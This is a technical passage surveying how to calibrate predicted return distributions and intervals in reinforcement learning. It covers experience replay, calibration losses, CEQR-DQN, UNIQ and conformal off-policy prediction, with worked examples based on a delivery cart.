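If we count 10 episodes, the rank is 11 × 0.95, rounded up to 11. There is no 11th score, so the interval is infinite. This is correct, because no finite interval built from 10 independent scores can guarantee 95% coverage without further assumptions. We would need at least 19 episodes, and making the 10 episodes longer would not help.

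Random draws from the buffer make this worse. With 19 draws, which appear to be just enough for a 95% target, Q is the largest draw. There is a 13% chance that none of the draws comes from the worst episode, and average coverage falls to just under 90%.

The same problem arises when a medical database has several measurements for each patient. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that such data are not exchangeable and proposes drawing one observation at random from each group, here a patient. It recommends repeating this subsampling and combining the results, which uses more of the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses all observations but treats the groups as the independent units.

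When scores vary within an episode, the additional steps carry some information, so the effective sample size usually lies between the number of episodes and the number of steps. It also depends on what the agent has to predict. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes predictions for new groups from predictions for further observations in a group already seen. For the cart, the first case is predicting the next shift, and the second is predicting a later part of the current shift, when the agent has already observed the effects of the worn wheel.

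### What replay does for learning

Replay is still useful for training. Besides reducing correlation, it lets the agent use each transition for several updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also credits it with preventing an agent from forgetting earlier parts of a task. For example, an agent that spends 10,000 steps failing at a late level of a game can keep training on transitions from earlier levels. Lim and Lee trace replay to a 1992 paper by Lin, and it became widely known through DQN, whose best-known version Mnih and colleagues published in 2015.

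Lim and Lee proved part of this benefit for an agent that learns expected returns in a table under a fixed policy. With a constant step size, the estimates never settle completely, and correlation between samples adds to the remaining error. Larger buffers and batches can reduce that part of the error. Several earlier proofs that they review deal with dependence by leaving a time gap between the samples used, much like thinning, rather than by relying on random draws.

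*On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that when the policy changes, a larger buffer makes updates less noisy but more biased, because more of the samples come from outdated policies. Calibration involves the same tradeoff. A long record gives a stable Q for a mixture of old policies, while a short one gives an unstable Q for something closer to the current policy. Training can tolerate some bias because later updates can correct it, but they can't undo a coverage failure once the return has fallen outside its interval.

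Replay does not guarantee stable learning either. *Learning to Play* cites an analysis of agents with replay in which larger networks led to more instability.

### Are learned return distributions accurate in practice?

In simulations with a fixed policy, Gan and colleagues found that intervals taken directly from QTD's quantiles covered less than their nominal 90%. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested a different use of the quantiles, comparing the risks of two actions. It tested QR-DQN, C51 and IQN, which each represent the return distribution differently, on MinAtar games, which are small versions of Atari games.

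Prasad looked for states where a model predicted a trade-off between its two best actions, with one better in bad cases and the other in good cases. To estimate the true return distributions, Prasad then restarted the game from a saved copy of each state, 2,000 times for each action. Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the simulations refuted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the agent. After correction for multiple testing, they confirmed none of the predicted trade-offs in the 1,617 states tested.

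Errors were easy to see in one group of Breakout states, where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 simulations gave the same return, but the network still predicted a spread of returns and a difference in risk. A fifth of QR-DQN's largest predicted trade-offs in that game occurred in such states. With more training, from 500,000 to 3 million steps, the agent's score in Breakout rose from 8.6 to 14.4, but the share of refuted predictions stayed above 80%.

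The refutation rate is hard to interpret because selecting the largest predictions also selects the largest errors. When Prasad randomly reassigned QR-DQN's predictions to other states, the simulations refuted 81% of the largest ones, compared with 79% for the original predictions. The model therefore placed risk in the right states no better than chance. These games also seem to contain very few real trade-offs, so there were few for the models to predict correctly. In a ten-step corridor with visible gambles of known size, the same test confirmed 97% of QR-DQN's predictions.

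Prasad suspects the combination of bootstrapped targets, a changing policy and a neural network, because all three agents share it. The experiments did not vary these factors separately. But the same kind of network could fit the true return distributions when trained on them directly, which suggests the training targets matter more than the network's capacity.

Prasad also tried to recalibrate the predicted trade-offs with held-out simulations, fitting a rule that could rescale but not reorder them. This worked in the corridor. In the MinAtar games, the only rule that reduced the number of refuted predictions shrank the largest predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the rescaled model no longer identified any real trade-offs.

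## Can calibration be built into the agent's training?

Calibrating after training leaves an agent with less data to train on, because it has to keep whole episodes out of its replay buffer. An alternative is to add to the training loss a term that grows when coverage is wrong. The agent can then train on all its data without stopping to calibrate. CEQR-DQN does this with a calibration term that Chung and colleagues designed for ordinary regression.

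### A loss that measures coverage

The calibration loss starts with a count. For a quantile level τ, let F̂ be the share of outcomes in the data at or below their predicted quantiles. The loss is then

- the average of max(y − ŷ, 0) if F̂ is below τ,
- the average of max(ŷ − y, 0) if F̂ is above τ,
- zero if F̂ equals τ.

For example, suppose a batch has ten shifts and τ = 0.9. Three totals exceed their predicted quantiles, by 2, 4 and 6 points. The other seven fall short by 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 20 points. Only 70% of the totals are covered, so the loss is (2 + 4 + 6)/10 = 1.2. The table shows what happens if we raise all ten predictions by the same amount.

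| Increase | Totals covered | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 of 10 | 9.3 |

The first one-point increase lowers the loss by 0.3, the share of totals above their predictions. In general, the slope is −(1 − F) when coverage F is too low and F when it is too high, so reducing the loss always moves a miscalibrated quantile in the right direction. Chung and colleagues prove that the true quantile minimises the expected loss, and that any quantile with the right average coverage on a data set minimises the loss on that data set. Once nine of the ten totals are covered, the model can't reduce this loss by moving a prediction closer to the missed total, although it could reduce the pinball loss that way.

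But the loss is also zero for the constant rule, which ignores the cart's battery. Chung and colleagues therefore add a sharpness term, the average distance between the predicted quantiles at levels τ and 1 − τ. The combined loss is (1 − λ) times the calibration loss plus λ times this width. They count the width only when the interval between the two quantiles contains more outcomes than it should, because narrowing an interval that already misses too often would make it miss more.

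Suppose the 10% quantile in the example is always 15 points below the 90% quantile. The interval between them should contain 80% of the totals but contains only 60%, so its width isn't included in the loss. With λ = 0.2, the combined loss is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. If the upper quantile is raised by 6 points, the interval contains 90% of the totals and is 21 points wide. The width is now included, and the combined loss is 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 21 = 11.64.

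The combined loss still doesn't distinguish the uneven rule, with 100% coverage on a full battery and 80% on a weak one, from the true quantiles, because their average coverage and width are the same. Chung and colleagues address this by changing the training batches. They sort the data by one input, split it into batches of neighbouring points, and repeat this for each input, alternating with ordinary random batches. In a batch of weak-battery shifts, 90% of totals fall below the uneven rule's upper endpoint instead of 95%, so its loss is no longer zero.

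They tested this on eight public data sets. The table gives the average gap between nominal and observed quantile levels across all eight, in percentage points.

| Training loss | Random batches | With grouped batches |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Combined calibration loss | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Grouping the batches helped about as much as changing the loss. On ten signals from a nuclear fusion experiment, with 468 inputs each, the average gap was 3.3 points for the calibration loss with grouped batches and 4.7 points for the pinball loss with random batches. Both the loss and the batching differed in this comparison, so it doesn't separate their effects.

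The networks trained for calibration were better calibrated, but on all eight public data sets they had a higher pinball loss on test data than those trained on the pinball loss. The best results on these data sets came from a different method, which estimates quantiles from groups of nearby inputs and then fits a model to the estimates. Chung and colleagues did not run it on the fusion data because nearby points are hard to find with so many input variables.

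### Calibrating on the training batches

Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight, Uncertainty-Aware Conformalized Visual Odometry*, used this loss in a method called conformalized joint prediction, which estimates a camera's position and orientation from its images. One network jointly learns an estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for each of six coordinates. The training loss is the sum of the squared error of the estimate, a regularisation term, the combined calibration loss and the interval score.

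The interval score is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. For a 90% interval, a miss of one unit adds 20 to the score. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, so for a single interval it adds no information beyond those losses. The method differs from quantile regression in its calibration term.

The method measures coverage on every training batch instead of on a calibration set, and assumes that the average over random batches is close to coverage on the whole training set. Stutts and colleagues call this a form of cross-conformal prediction. However, cross-conformal prediction scores each data point with a model that has not trained on it. Here the model trains on every point, so overfitting can hide a shortfall in coverage.

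Measuring coverage on small batches also introduces a bias. Suppose the model is a single constant with a true coverage of exactly 90%, and each batch has 32 independent outcomes. No batch can have exactly 90% of its outcomes covered. About 60% of batches have at least 29 covered, and these push the constant down with an average slope of 0.94. The other 40% push it up with an average slope of only 0.15. The constant therefore tends to fall below its correct starting value.

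The average slope is F − P(F̂ < τ), where F is the true coverage, F̂ is the coverage in a batch, and τ is the target. Training therefore settles where the true coverage equals the probability that a batch shows too little coverage. For the 90% quantile, this happens at about 83% with batches of 32 and about 89% with batches of 1,000. For an interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles, both ends move inward, and coverage settles at about 78% instead of 90% with batches of 32. Adding the pinball loss reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Chung and colleagues' networks were still better calibrated than the pinball networks, so the bias did not outweigh the benefit in their experiments.

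The published formula for the interval's calibration term has another problem. Chung and colleagues compare each quantile's coverage with that quantile's own level, but Stutts and colleagues compare the whole interval's coverage with 90% and then push both ends in the same direction. If coverage is too low, the upper end rises, as it should, but the lower end rises too, which narrows an interval that is already too narrow.

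The interval score works against this. Stutts and colleagues average two versions of it, with α set to 0.05 and 0.95, and the average is smallest when 4.75% of outcomes fall beyond each end of the interval, which gives 90.5% coverage. If we take the formulas as printed, with λ = 0.5 and large batches, the total loss settles where about 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 7% above it, which gives 84% coverage of the training data.

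Stutts and colleagues compared four methods on one indoor scene and judged joint prediction the best. Its intervals widened where the lighting was poor. They were also wider with a smaller image network, and adding noise to the images widened them further. These properties are useful for a robot, but they concern the width of the intervals and would not reveal that coverage was 84%.

Two statements about conformal prediction in this paper need correcting, because they make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

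- It describes CQR as departing from the assumption of exchangeability by splitting the data. Splitting only avoids refitting the model for every candidate outcome. The calibration scores and the new score must still be exchangeable, which *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) gives as the only requirement for marginal coverage.
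- It writes the guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 and calls this marginal coverage. A probability at a fixed input x is conditional coverage, which no method can guarantee with useful intervals.

### How CEQR-DQN works

CEQR-DQN adds calibration and a second set of outputs to QR-DQN. Stutts and colleagues wanted an agent that separates two reasons for an uncertain return. The game may be random, in which case more experience won't reduce the uncertainty, or the agent may not have seen enough. An agent that can tell these apart can explore where it has something to learn.

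The network has two parts that share the same image features. One outputs 50 quantiles of the return for each action, as in QR-DQN. The other is an evidential model, which treats a training target as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. It outputs four numbers that describe which means and variances are plausible: a centre c, a shape a, a scale b and an amount of evidence v.

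The expected variance of the target is b/(a − 1), and the variance of its unknown mean is b/(v(a − 1)). With a = 3 and b = 8, the expected variance is 4, and the standard deviation of the mean is 1 point if v = 4 and 0.2 points if v = 100. The evidence v thus acts like a count of past observations, but the network outputs it, so it can be large for a state the agent has hardly ever visited.

CEQR-DQN produces these four numbers at the 5% and 95% levels for each of the 50 target quantiles. The two centres are the ends of a 90% band around the target.

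1. For each action, average the 50 return quantiles.
2. Compute the action's lack of knowledge from the standard deviations of the evidential means, and its randomness from the width of the band.
3. If the agent should avoid risk, subtract a multiple of the randomness from the average.
4. Draw a random score for each action from a normal distribution around this average, with a variance proportional to the lack of knowledge.
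5. Take the action with the highest score.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, a standard method by which it explores less as it learns more. If two actions have average scores of 20 and 19 points, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the agent picks the second action 24% of the time. If both standard deviations fall to 0.2 points, it picks the second action about once in 5,000 choices.

CEQR-DQN combines several losses in training. For the return quantiles, it adds the combined calibration loss, with λ = 0.5, to QR-DQN's smoothed quantile loss. This calibration loss compares the share of bootstrapped targets below each quantile with the quantile's level. For the evidential part, one loss is lower when the parameters make the observed targets more likely. Another multiplies the total evidence, 2v + a + 1/b, by the pinball loss, so that confident errors are penalized most. CEQR-DQN then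 applies the calibration loss and the interval score to the 90% band, comparing the whole band's coverage with 90%, as in joint prediction.

The printed sharpness term looks wrong. For a predicted quantile q̂ at level τ, the formula is (1 − q̂) − q̂ when τ is at most 0.5 and q̂ − (1 − q̂) when τ is above 0.5. Chung and colleagues use the prediction at level 1 − τ in place of 1 − q̂, which has no meaning for a return of 30 points. The difference is harmless for the return quantiles because it cancels when the terms are summed over any set of levels symmetric around 0.5. For example, with a 5% quantile of 11 and a 95% quantile of 29, the printed terms are −21 and 57 and the original terms are 18 and 18, and both pairs add up to 36.

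A more important difference is that CEQR-DQN penalises width even when coverage is too low. With λ = 0.5, lowering an upper quantile by one point reduces the width penalty by half a point and raises the calibration loss by at most half a point. The combined loss therefore favours narrower intervals whatever the data, and only the other losses keep the quantiles apart. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) combines similar quantile, coverage and width losses, but penalises large widths only when the interval contains the outcome.

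### Higher scores, but no coverage figures

Stutts and colleagues tested CEQR-DQN on the five MinAtar games, with 25 random seeds and 2.5 million frames of training. They compared it with UA-DQN, an earlier agent that estimates the same two kinds of uncertainty from the disagreement between two networks. The table gives the highest score in any single episode.

| Game | CEQR-DQN | UA-DQN |
|---|---|---|
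| Asterix | 158 | 95 |
| Breakout | 4,481 | 2,457 |
| Freeway | 65 | 69 |
| Seaquest | 199 | 95 |
| Space Invaders | 4,677 | 2,231 |

CEQR-DQN scored higher than UA-DQN in every game except Freeway, where rewards are scarce and, according to Stutts and colleagues, a simpler model does better. They also report that CEQR-DQN learned faster. They attribute part of the gain to calibration and plot the scores of a version without it, but they list maximum scores only for the full version and UA-DQN.

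The comparison gives CEQR-DQN an advantage because its weight on uncertainty when choosing actions was set separately for each game, at values from 0.0002 to 0.01, while UA-DQN used 0.2 in all five. Some of the difference in scores may come from this tuning.

Stutts and colleagues also switched off sticky actions, a MinAtar setting that repeats the agent's previous action 10% of the time. They say the random repeats work against exploration and hinder calibration. But sticky actions are a source of randomness in the return, which calibrated quantiles should describe. Similar randomness can't be switched off in a physical system, such as a delivery cart whose wheels sometimes slip.

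The CEQR-DQN paper doesn't report coverage for any game, in either its main results or its appendix. It discusses coverage only for a synthetic curve with 1,000 test points, where inputs outside the training range kept the model from reaching 90%. Game scores can't replace a measurement of coverage, because CEQR-DQN ranks actions by the average of their quantiles, which stays the same if every quantile moves twice as far from it. The weight on randomness was also zero in the reported runs, so the width of the 90% band had no direct effect on the agent's choices.

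### Why the conformal guarantee does not carry over

Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, since it assumes that new observations resemble earlier ones. Their example is a robot in a maze that keeps entering unfamiliar paths. They suggest using the calibration loss to guide training instead.

CEQR-DQN would have no conformal guarantee even if every new state resembled the old ones. The rank argument requires held-out scores from one fixed function, but CEQR-DQN measures coverage on the same batches it uses to train the network. The network also changes after each batch, so the measured coverage applies to an earlier version of it.

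The coverage count also uses bootstrapped targets, and an interval can contain the target without containing the return. Larger batches would reduce the bias from counting, and a separate calibration buffer would supply held-out scores, but neither would solve this problem.

*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) notes that methods which train on conformal intervals usually lose the coverage guarantee unless a further calibration step follows. An agent could add this step by freezing its network and policy, running new episodes, and computing conformity scores from complete returns. The guarantee would come entirely from the new episodes, and the calibration loss would affect only the intervals' width and how evenly they cover different states.

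That can still be valuable because training, particularly with grouped batches, can move coverage from full-battery shifts to weak-battery ones, which CQR's uniform correction can't do. CEQR-DQN draws ordinary random batches from its buffer, so it gives up this advantage, but an agent could group stored transitions by state without otherwise changing replay.

However, training for a property of the return distribution does not ensure that the agent learns it. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents on three MinAtar games to maximise the average of the worst quarter of returns. The agents scored well, but simulations refuted 88% to 98% of their largest predicted trade-offs between risk and reward and confirmed none. Averaging five networks lowered the refuted share from 95–100% to 57–98%. Prasad concludes that passing a calibration check is not enough, because a model can pass it without containing any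 information useful for a decision.

### Using held-out errors to set an agent's caution

Held-out scores can also be used in training without replacing the main loss. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) does this for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and can't try actions itself. The agent can overestimate actions that are rare in the log, and it has no way to correct the error by testing them. Offline methods therefore learn cautious values, usually with the same degree of caution in every state. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* also combines conformal prediction with offline learning, to choose ventilator settings from intensive-care records.

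UNIQ builds on a method that learns expectiles, which are like quantiles but come from squared errors instead of absolute errors. The 0.5 expectile is the mean, and higher levels give more optimistic values. UNIQ sets a separate level for each state.

1. Hold out 20% of the transitions in the log, and train several value networks on the rest.
2. For each held-out transition, compute the score |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the networks' average value estimate, s the state and s′ the next state.
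3. Take the conformal 90% quantile of these scores, Q, and recompute it every 5,000 training steps.
4. In each state, divide the standard deviation of the networks' estimates by Q.
5. Set the expectile level near its maximum if this ratio is well below 1, and near 0.5 if it is well above 1.

With Q = 2 and a maximum level of 0.9, the level is 0.89 when the networks disagree by 0.4 points, 0.70 when they disagree by 2 points, and 0.50, the most cautious setting, when they disagree by 4 points.

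The conformal guarantee covers only the score. A new transition drawn at random from the same log has a score of at most Q with a probability of at least 90%, for the networks as they are when Q is computed. The score is the distance to a bootstrapped target, so the guarantee does not cover the return. It also does not apply to the states that the new policy will visit. Upadhyay describes Q as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state, and notes that coverage holds only at calibration time.

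In an appendix, Upadhyay also argues that the ratio exceeds 1 in at most 10% of the states in the log. This doesn't follow, because the scores and the disagreement are different quantities. The networks could disagree by 3 points in every state while 90% of the scores are below 2. The guarantee for the scores is also in doubt, because Upadhyay used the held-out calibration data to choose another setting, κ, which determines how much to subtract from a value when the networks disagree. κ affects training, so the score function depends on the calibration data.

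On nine simulated robot tasks, UNIQ's average normalised score over three seeds was 85.2, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for the best method, which needs about ten times as much memory. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from conformal calibration. In a single-seed test on four tasks, with κ held the same, UNIQ averaged 48.0 with calibration and 45.2 without. In one of these tasks, removing calibration appeared to lower the score from 59.3 to 16.1, but the two runs used different values of κ. At the κ used in the run without calibration, the full method scored 13.7.

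## How can the return of a fixed policy be given a valid interval?

An agent can get a valid interval for its return by freezing its policy and network, then calibrating on new, independent episodes. The cart's agent would predict the total at the start of each of n calibration shifts, record the actual total at the end, and apply CQR to the n scores. If the shifts' starting conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution, the rank argument applies no matter how correlated the steps within each shift are.

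### A band around the whole episode

A warehouse manager may also want to know how the reward should build up during the shift, to spot a bad shift early. This needs a band that contains the running total at every step, which is harder than covering each step separately. The permitted misses can be split between the steps. With 50 steps and a 10% miss rate for the whole shift, each step may miss only 0.2% of the time, which requires at least 499 calibration shifts. The band is also wider than necessary if the same bad shifts cause the misses at many steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls splitting the misses the naive approach and instead uses a single score for the whole trajectory.

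Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, construct such a score as follows.

1. On a training set of episodes, fit a lower and an upper quantile of the running total at each step, using only the starting state as input.
2. In every other episode, measure how far the running total lies outside this range at each step, counting zero if it is inside.
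3. Use some of these episodes to estimate the standard deviation of that distance at each step.
4. In each remaining episode, divide the distances by the standard deviations and take the largest result as the episode's score.
5. Take the usual conformal quantile of the scores, β, and widen the range at each step by β standard deviations.

Suppose the standard deviations at three checkpoints are 1, 2 and 4 points, and a shift is outside its range by 0, 3 and 4 points. The scaled distances are 0, 1.5 and 1, and the score is the largest of these, 1.5. If β is 2, the band widens by 2, 4 and 8 points. A new shift stays inside the band whenever its score is at most β, so the guarantee from the rank argument holds for all checkpoints at once. In a simulation with ten strongly correlated variables and an 80% target, dividing the allowed miss rate among the variables gave intervals 33% wider than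 using a joint score.

Dietterich and Hostetler tested the method on two simulated problems with a fixed policy. One was clearing an invasive tree, the tamarisk, from a river network over 50 steps. The other was a 57-step battle in the video game StarCraft 2, in which the enemy receives a random number of reinforcements. They tried four sample sizes, from 250 to 2,000 episodes, and four coverage targets, from 80% to 99%, and checked coverage on 5,000 further episodes. The table counts the settings in which coverage reached the target, allowing for sampling error in the test.

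| Method | Tamarisk | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected quantiles | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Conformal band | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Conformal band with a higher rank | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The ten StarCraft failures don't contradict the guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. The higher rank in the last row protects against an unlucky calibration set.

Average coverage again hid large differences between starting states. In StarCraft, the agent's side outnumbered the enemy by at least ten units in 21 starting states, and 13 of these had significantly more misses than the permitted 10%. With 20 units against 7, the running total left the band in 38% of episodes. Dietterich and Hostetler recommend looking for clusters of misses and calibrating separately in those regions. They found little sign of such clusters in the tamarisk problem.

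### The probability of reaching a target

Sometimes the manager has a target, such as 45 points, and wants to know how likely the cart is to reach it. CQR can't always answer this, because it computes a separate correction for each coverage level. Suppose the fitted 90% interval runs from 10 to 30 and its correction is −1, while the fitted 80% interval runs from 12 to 28 and its correction is +1. Both corrected intervals run from 11 to 29, so we can't tell whether to assign that range a probability of 80% or 90%.

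*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) avoids this by correcting probabilities instead of points. Its method, probability-space conformalized quantile regression (PCQR), uses the model's full distribution function F̂, where F̂(y) is the predicted probability that the total is at most y. The conformity score of an observed total y is |1/2 − F̂(y)|. If the conformal quantile of these scores is 0.47, the interval runs from the model's 3% quantile to its 97% quantile.

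The same calibration data can correct a predicted probability. Suppose the model gives today's shift a 5% chance of ending below 45 points. In 3 of 19 calibration shifts, the total was below the model's 5% quantile for that shift. PCQR therefore estimates today's probability as 3/20 + 1/40 = 17.5%, where 1/40 is half a rank. To estimate the probability that the total falls in a target range, PCQR subtracts the corrected probability at the lower end from the one at the upper end.

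Guyer and Dietterich used the same two problems, with 2,500 episodes for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. With an 80% target, average coverage over five random splits was 80.3% in StarCraft and 79.9% in the tamarisk problem. At every step, they also predicted the probability that the final total would fall in a given range. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft and 0.4 in the tamarisk problem. A constant forecast of 80% would also have had a small gap, because about 80% of episodes ended in that range. But unlike a constant forecast, many of their forecasts moved close to 0% or 100% by the end of the episode.

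These probabilities are guaranteed only on average over thresholds that vary like the outcomes themselves, not for one threshold that the manager always uses, such as 45 points. The guarantee also applies to each step separately, so an alarm that checks the probability at all 57 steps has more chances to go off by mistake. If the model is so overconfident that more than 10% of returns lie beyond its most extreme quantiles, PCQR cannot reach 90% coverage because it can only choose among the model's quantiles, whereas CQR can move the ends of the interval outwards as far as necessary.

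### What independent episodes cost

Dietterich and Hostetler suggest at least 500 episodes for reasonably tight bands, far more than the nine that a 90% guarantee requires. If the cart works one shift a day, 500 shifts take about 16 months, and the agent can't change its policy during that time. A simulator can produce the episodes in minutes, but the guarantee then carries over to the warehouse only if the simulator behaves like it.

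The episodes also have to come from the policy whose return we want to predict, called the target policy. This is a serious restriction when the policy is new and might be dangerous, because the agent would have to run it hundreds of times to find out how badly it can go. The alternative is to use a log from another policy, called the behaviour policy.

### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for cases where the calibration data and the new data come from different distributions. It weights each calibration score in proportion to how often its input occurs in the new distribution relative to the old one. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2023) builds on this method.

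Suppose the cart drives as before, but the warehouse shortens charging times, so the share of shifts that start with a weak battery rises from half to three quarters. Weak-battery shifts become 1.5 times as common and full-battery shifts half as common. Only the ratio matters, so the weights can be 3 for weak-battery shifts and 1 for full-battery shifts. Here are nine calibration scores in order.

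| Score | Battery | Weight | Running total of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Full | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Full | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | Weak | 3 | 5 |
| 1.1 | Full | 1 | 6 |
| 1.6 | Weak | 3 | 9 |
| 1.8 | Full | 1 | 10 |
| 2.1 | Full | 1 | 11 |
| 2.8 | Weak | 3 | 14 |
| 4.0 | Weak | 3 | 17 |

Suppose the target is 80% and the next shift starts with a weak battery. Its own weight of 3 also counts, which brings the total weight to 20. Q is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 16, which is 80% of 20, so Q is 4.0. Without weights, Q would be the eighth of the nine scores, which is 2.8.

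This works because of a small change to the rank argument. If we know the ten scores but not which belongs to the new shift, each one is the new score with probability proportional to its weight. With equal weights, each probability is 1/10, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

The new shift's weight also prevents a finite interval when there is too little relevant data. If it were 5 instead of 3, the nine scores would hold only 17 of 22 units, or 77%. Their cumulative weight would never reach 80%, so the interval would be infinite.

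### When the actions differ

Weighting the starting states can't correct for how a new policy changes the return from the same start. Weighting each score by how much more likely its return is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy can, but this requires a model of the return distribution under both policies, and the return distribution is what we are trying to find. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to such a model, the weighted intervals no longer reached their target coverage.

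Their own method selects data so that the actions have the right frequencies. Suppose the cart makes one decision per shift, and the behaviour policy takes the short route 80% of the time and the long route 20%. The target policy takes each half of the time. Drawing an action from the target policy for every logged shift, and keeping the shift if the two actions match, does not correct the frequencies. This keeps 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all shifts as short-route shifts and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% as long-route ones, so the ratio is still four to one.

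Zhang and colleagues instead draw the action with probabilities proportional to the ratio of the target policy to the behaviour policy. The ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives probabilities of 20% and 80%. Matching shifts are now 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the log for one route and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% for the other, so each route makes up half of the sample. The method keeps 32% of shifts in this state and more in states where the policies nearly agree. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this difference between states, using only the action probabilities.

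This gives at least the target coverage for any sample size if we know the behaviour policy's probabilities, but only asymptotically if we have to estimate them. We can know them if the agent logs the probability of each action it takes. The agent must also sometimes take every action that the target policy might take, because a log from an agent that always chose the action it rated highest contains no information about the others.

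When the target policy is deterministic, one can calibrate on the logged cases whose action matches the one the policy would choose. These cases have the right actions, but their mix of states still needs correcting. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) also calibrates on logged cases that match the new rule's action.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment with two million daily users of a short-video app. The company had randomly shown some of them a pop-up that recommended the search function, so it knew the behaviour policy exactly. Four versions of the method, all with a 90% target, covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of users' search frequencies. This problem involved only one decision, and their longest simulation involved five.

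### Why long episodes are a problem

With several decisions, an episode is useful only if its actions match at every step. If 32% of shifts remain after each decision, about 0.3% remain after five, or 7 out of 2,000. Practically no episodes with 20 decisions would be left. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that keeps and weights every episode, but the weights become very uneven.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy chooses the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The probability ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8. A 20-step episode in which the cart always takes the first action has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If the cart always takes the second action, the weight is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01.

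Few episodes are this extreme, so the average effect is milder. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight. For two policies that differ by just ten percentage points at each step, 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 460 if each episode has 20 steps, but only 20 if each has 100 steps.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) applies weighted conformal prediction to whole trajectories and faces the same problem. Gan and colleagues point out a second difficulty, which is that the weight of the new episode depends on actions the agent has not taken yet, so one has to average over all the trajectories it might follow. The approximation that Foffano and colleagues propose needs further modelling assumptions, and Gan and colleagues expect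 it to be unstable over long horizons.

Methods for estimating expected returns can avoid the product of ratios, for example by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) lists several papers on this. These methods don't directly solve the problem for intervals, because an expected return is a sum of one expectation per step, while the distribution of a return depends on the joint distribution of the rewards along a path.

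### Calibrating on short segments

Gan and colleagues limit the product to a few steps by not waiting for the complete return. They observe k rewards and let the learned model supply the rest. The result is a pseudo-return,

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏG̃,

where G̃ is a random draw from the learned return distribution at the state reached after k steps. With γ = 0.8, k = 3, rewards of 2, 1 and 2, and a draw of 7, the pseudo-return is 2 + 0.8 + 1.28 + 0.512 × 7, or about 7.7.

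A bootstrapped target is a pseudo-return with k = 1, and a longer segment reduces the influence of the model's errors. In the earlier task with a constant reward and a true return of 10, an estimate of 5 gave a one-step target of 5.5. With k = 10 the pseudo-return is 8.3, and k must reach 22 to bring it within 0.5 of the true return.

The full method has five steps.

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration buffer, and learn the return distribution of the target policy and its mean v̂(s) from the training set.
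2. Estimate a weight for each segment of k steps in the buffer.
3. Draw a few hundred segments at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and compute the score |pseudo-return − v̂(s)| for each.
4. Take a high quantile q of these scores. The interval for a new state s is v̂(s) ± q.
5. Repeat the draw 50 times and combine the intervals.

The weights correct for differences in where segments start and in policy. The goal is to predict the return from a starting state, but most segments in the buffer begin later in a trajectory, so Gan and colleagues train a classifier to tell starting states from the others. A state with a 75% predicted probability of being a starting state has odds of 3 to 1, so the method draws it nine times as often as a state with odds of 1 to 3. If the data come from another policy, they also multiply the weight by the k ratios of the actions' probabilities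 under the two policies. With k = 3 and each ratio equal to 1.2, the product of the ratios is only about 1.7.

Mixing early and late states assumes that the return from a state does not depend on when the cart reaches it. This is true of tasks that never end, for which Gan and colleagues designed the method, but not of a shift that stops after eight hours. For such a shift, the cart's state would have to include the time left, and then no later state would resemble the starting state.

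Gan and colleagues combine the 50 intervals with a technique that Zhang and colleagues also use. It gives each interval a miss rate of αξ, where α is the miss rate allowed for the combined interval and ξ is a setting between 0 and 1. The combined interval contains every value that lies in at least a share 1 − ξ of the 50. With α = 0.1 and ξ = 0.8, each interval misses at most 8% of the time, so on average at most 8% of the 50 miss. The combined interval misses only if more than 80% of them miss, which can happen at most 10% of the time, because otherwise the average would be above 8%.

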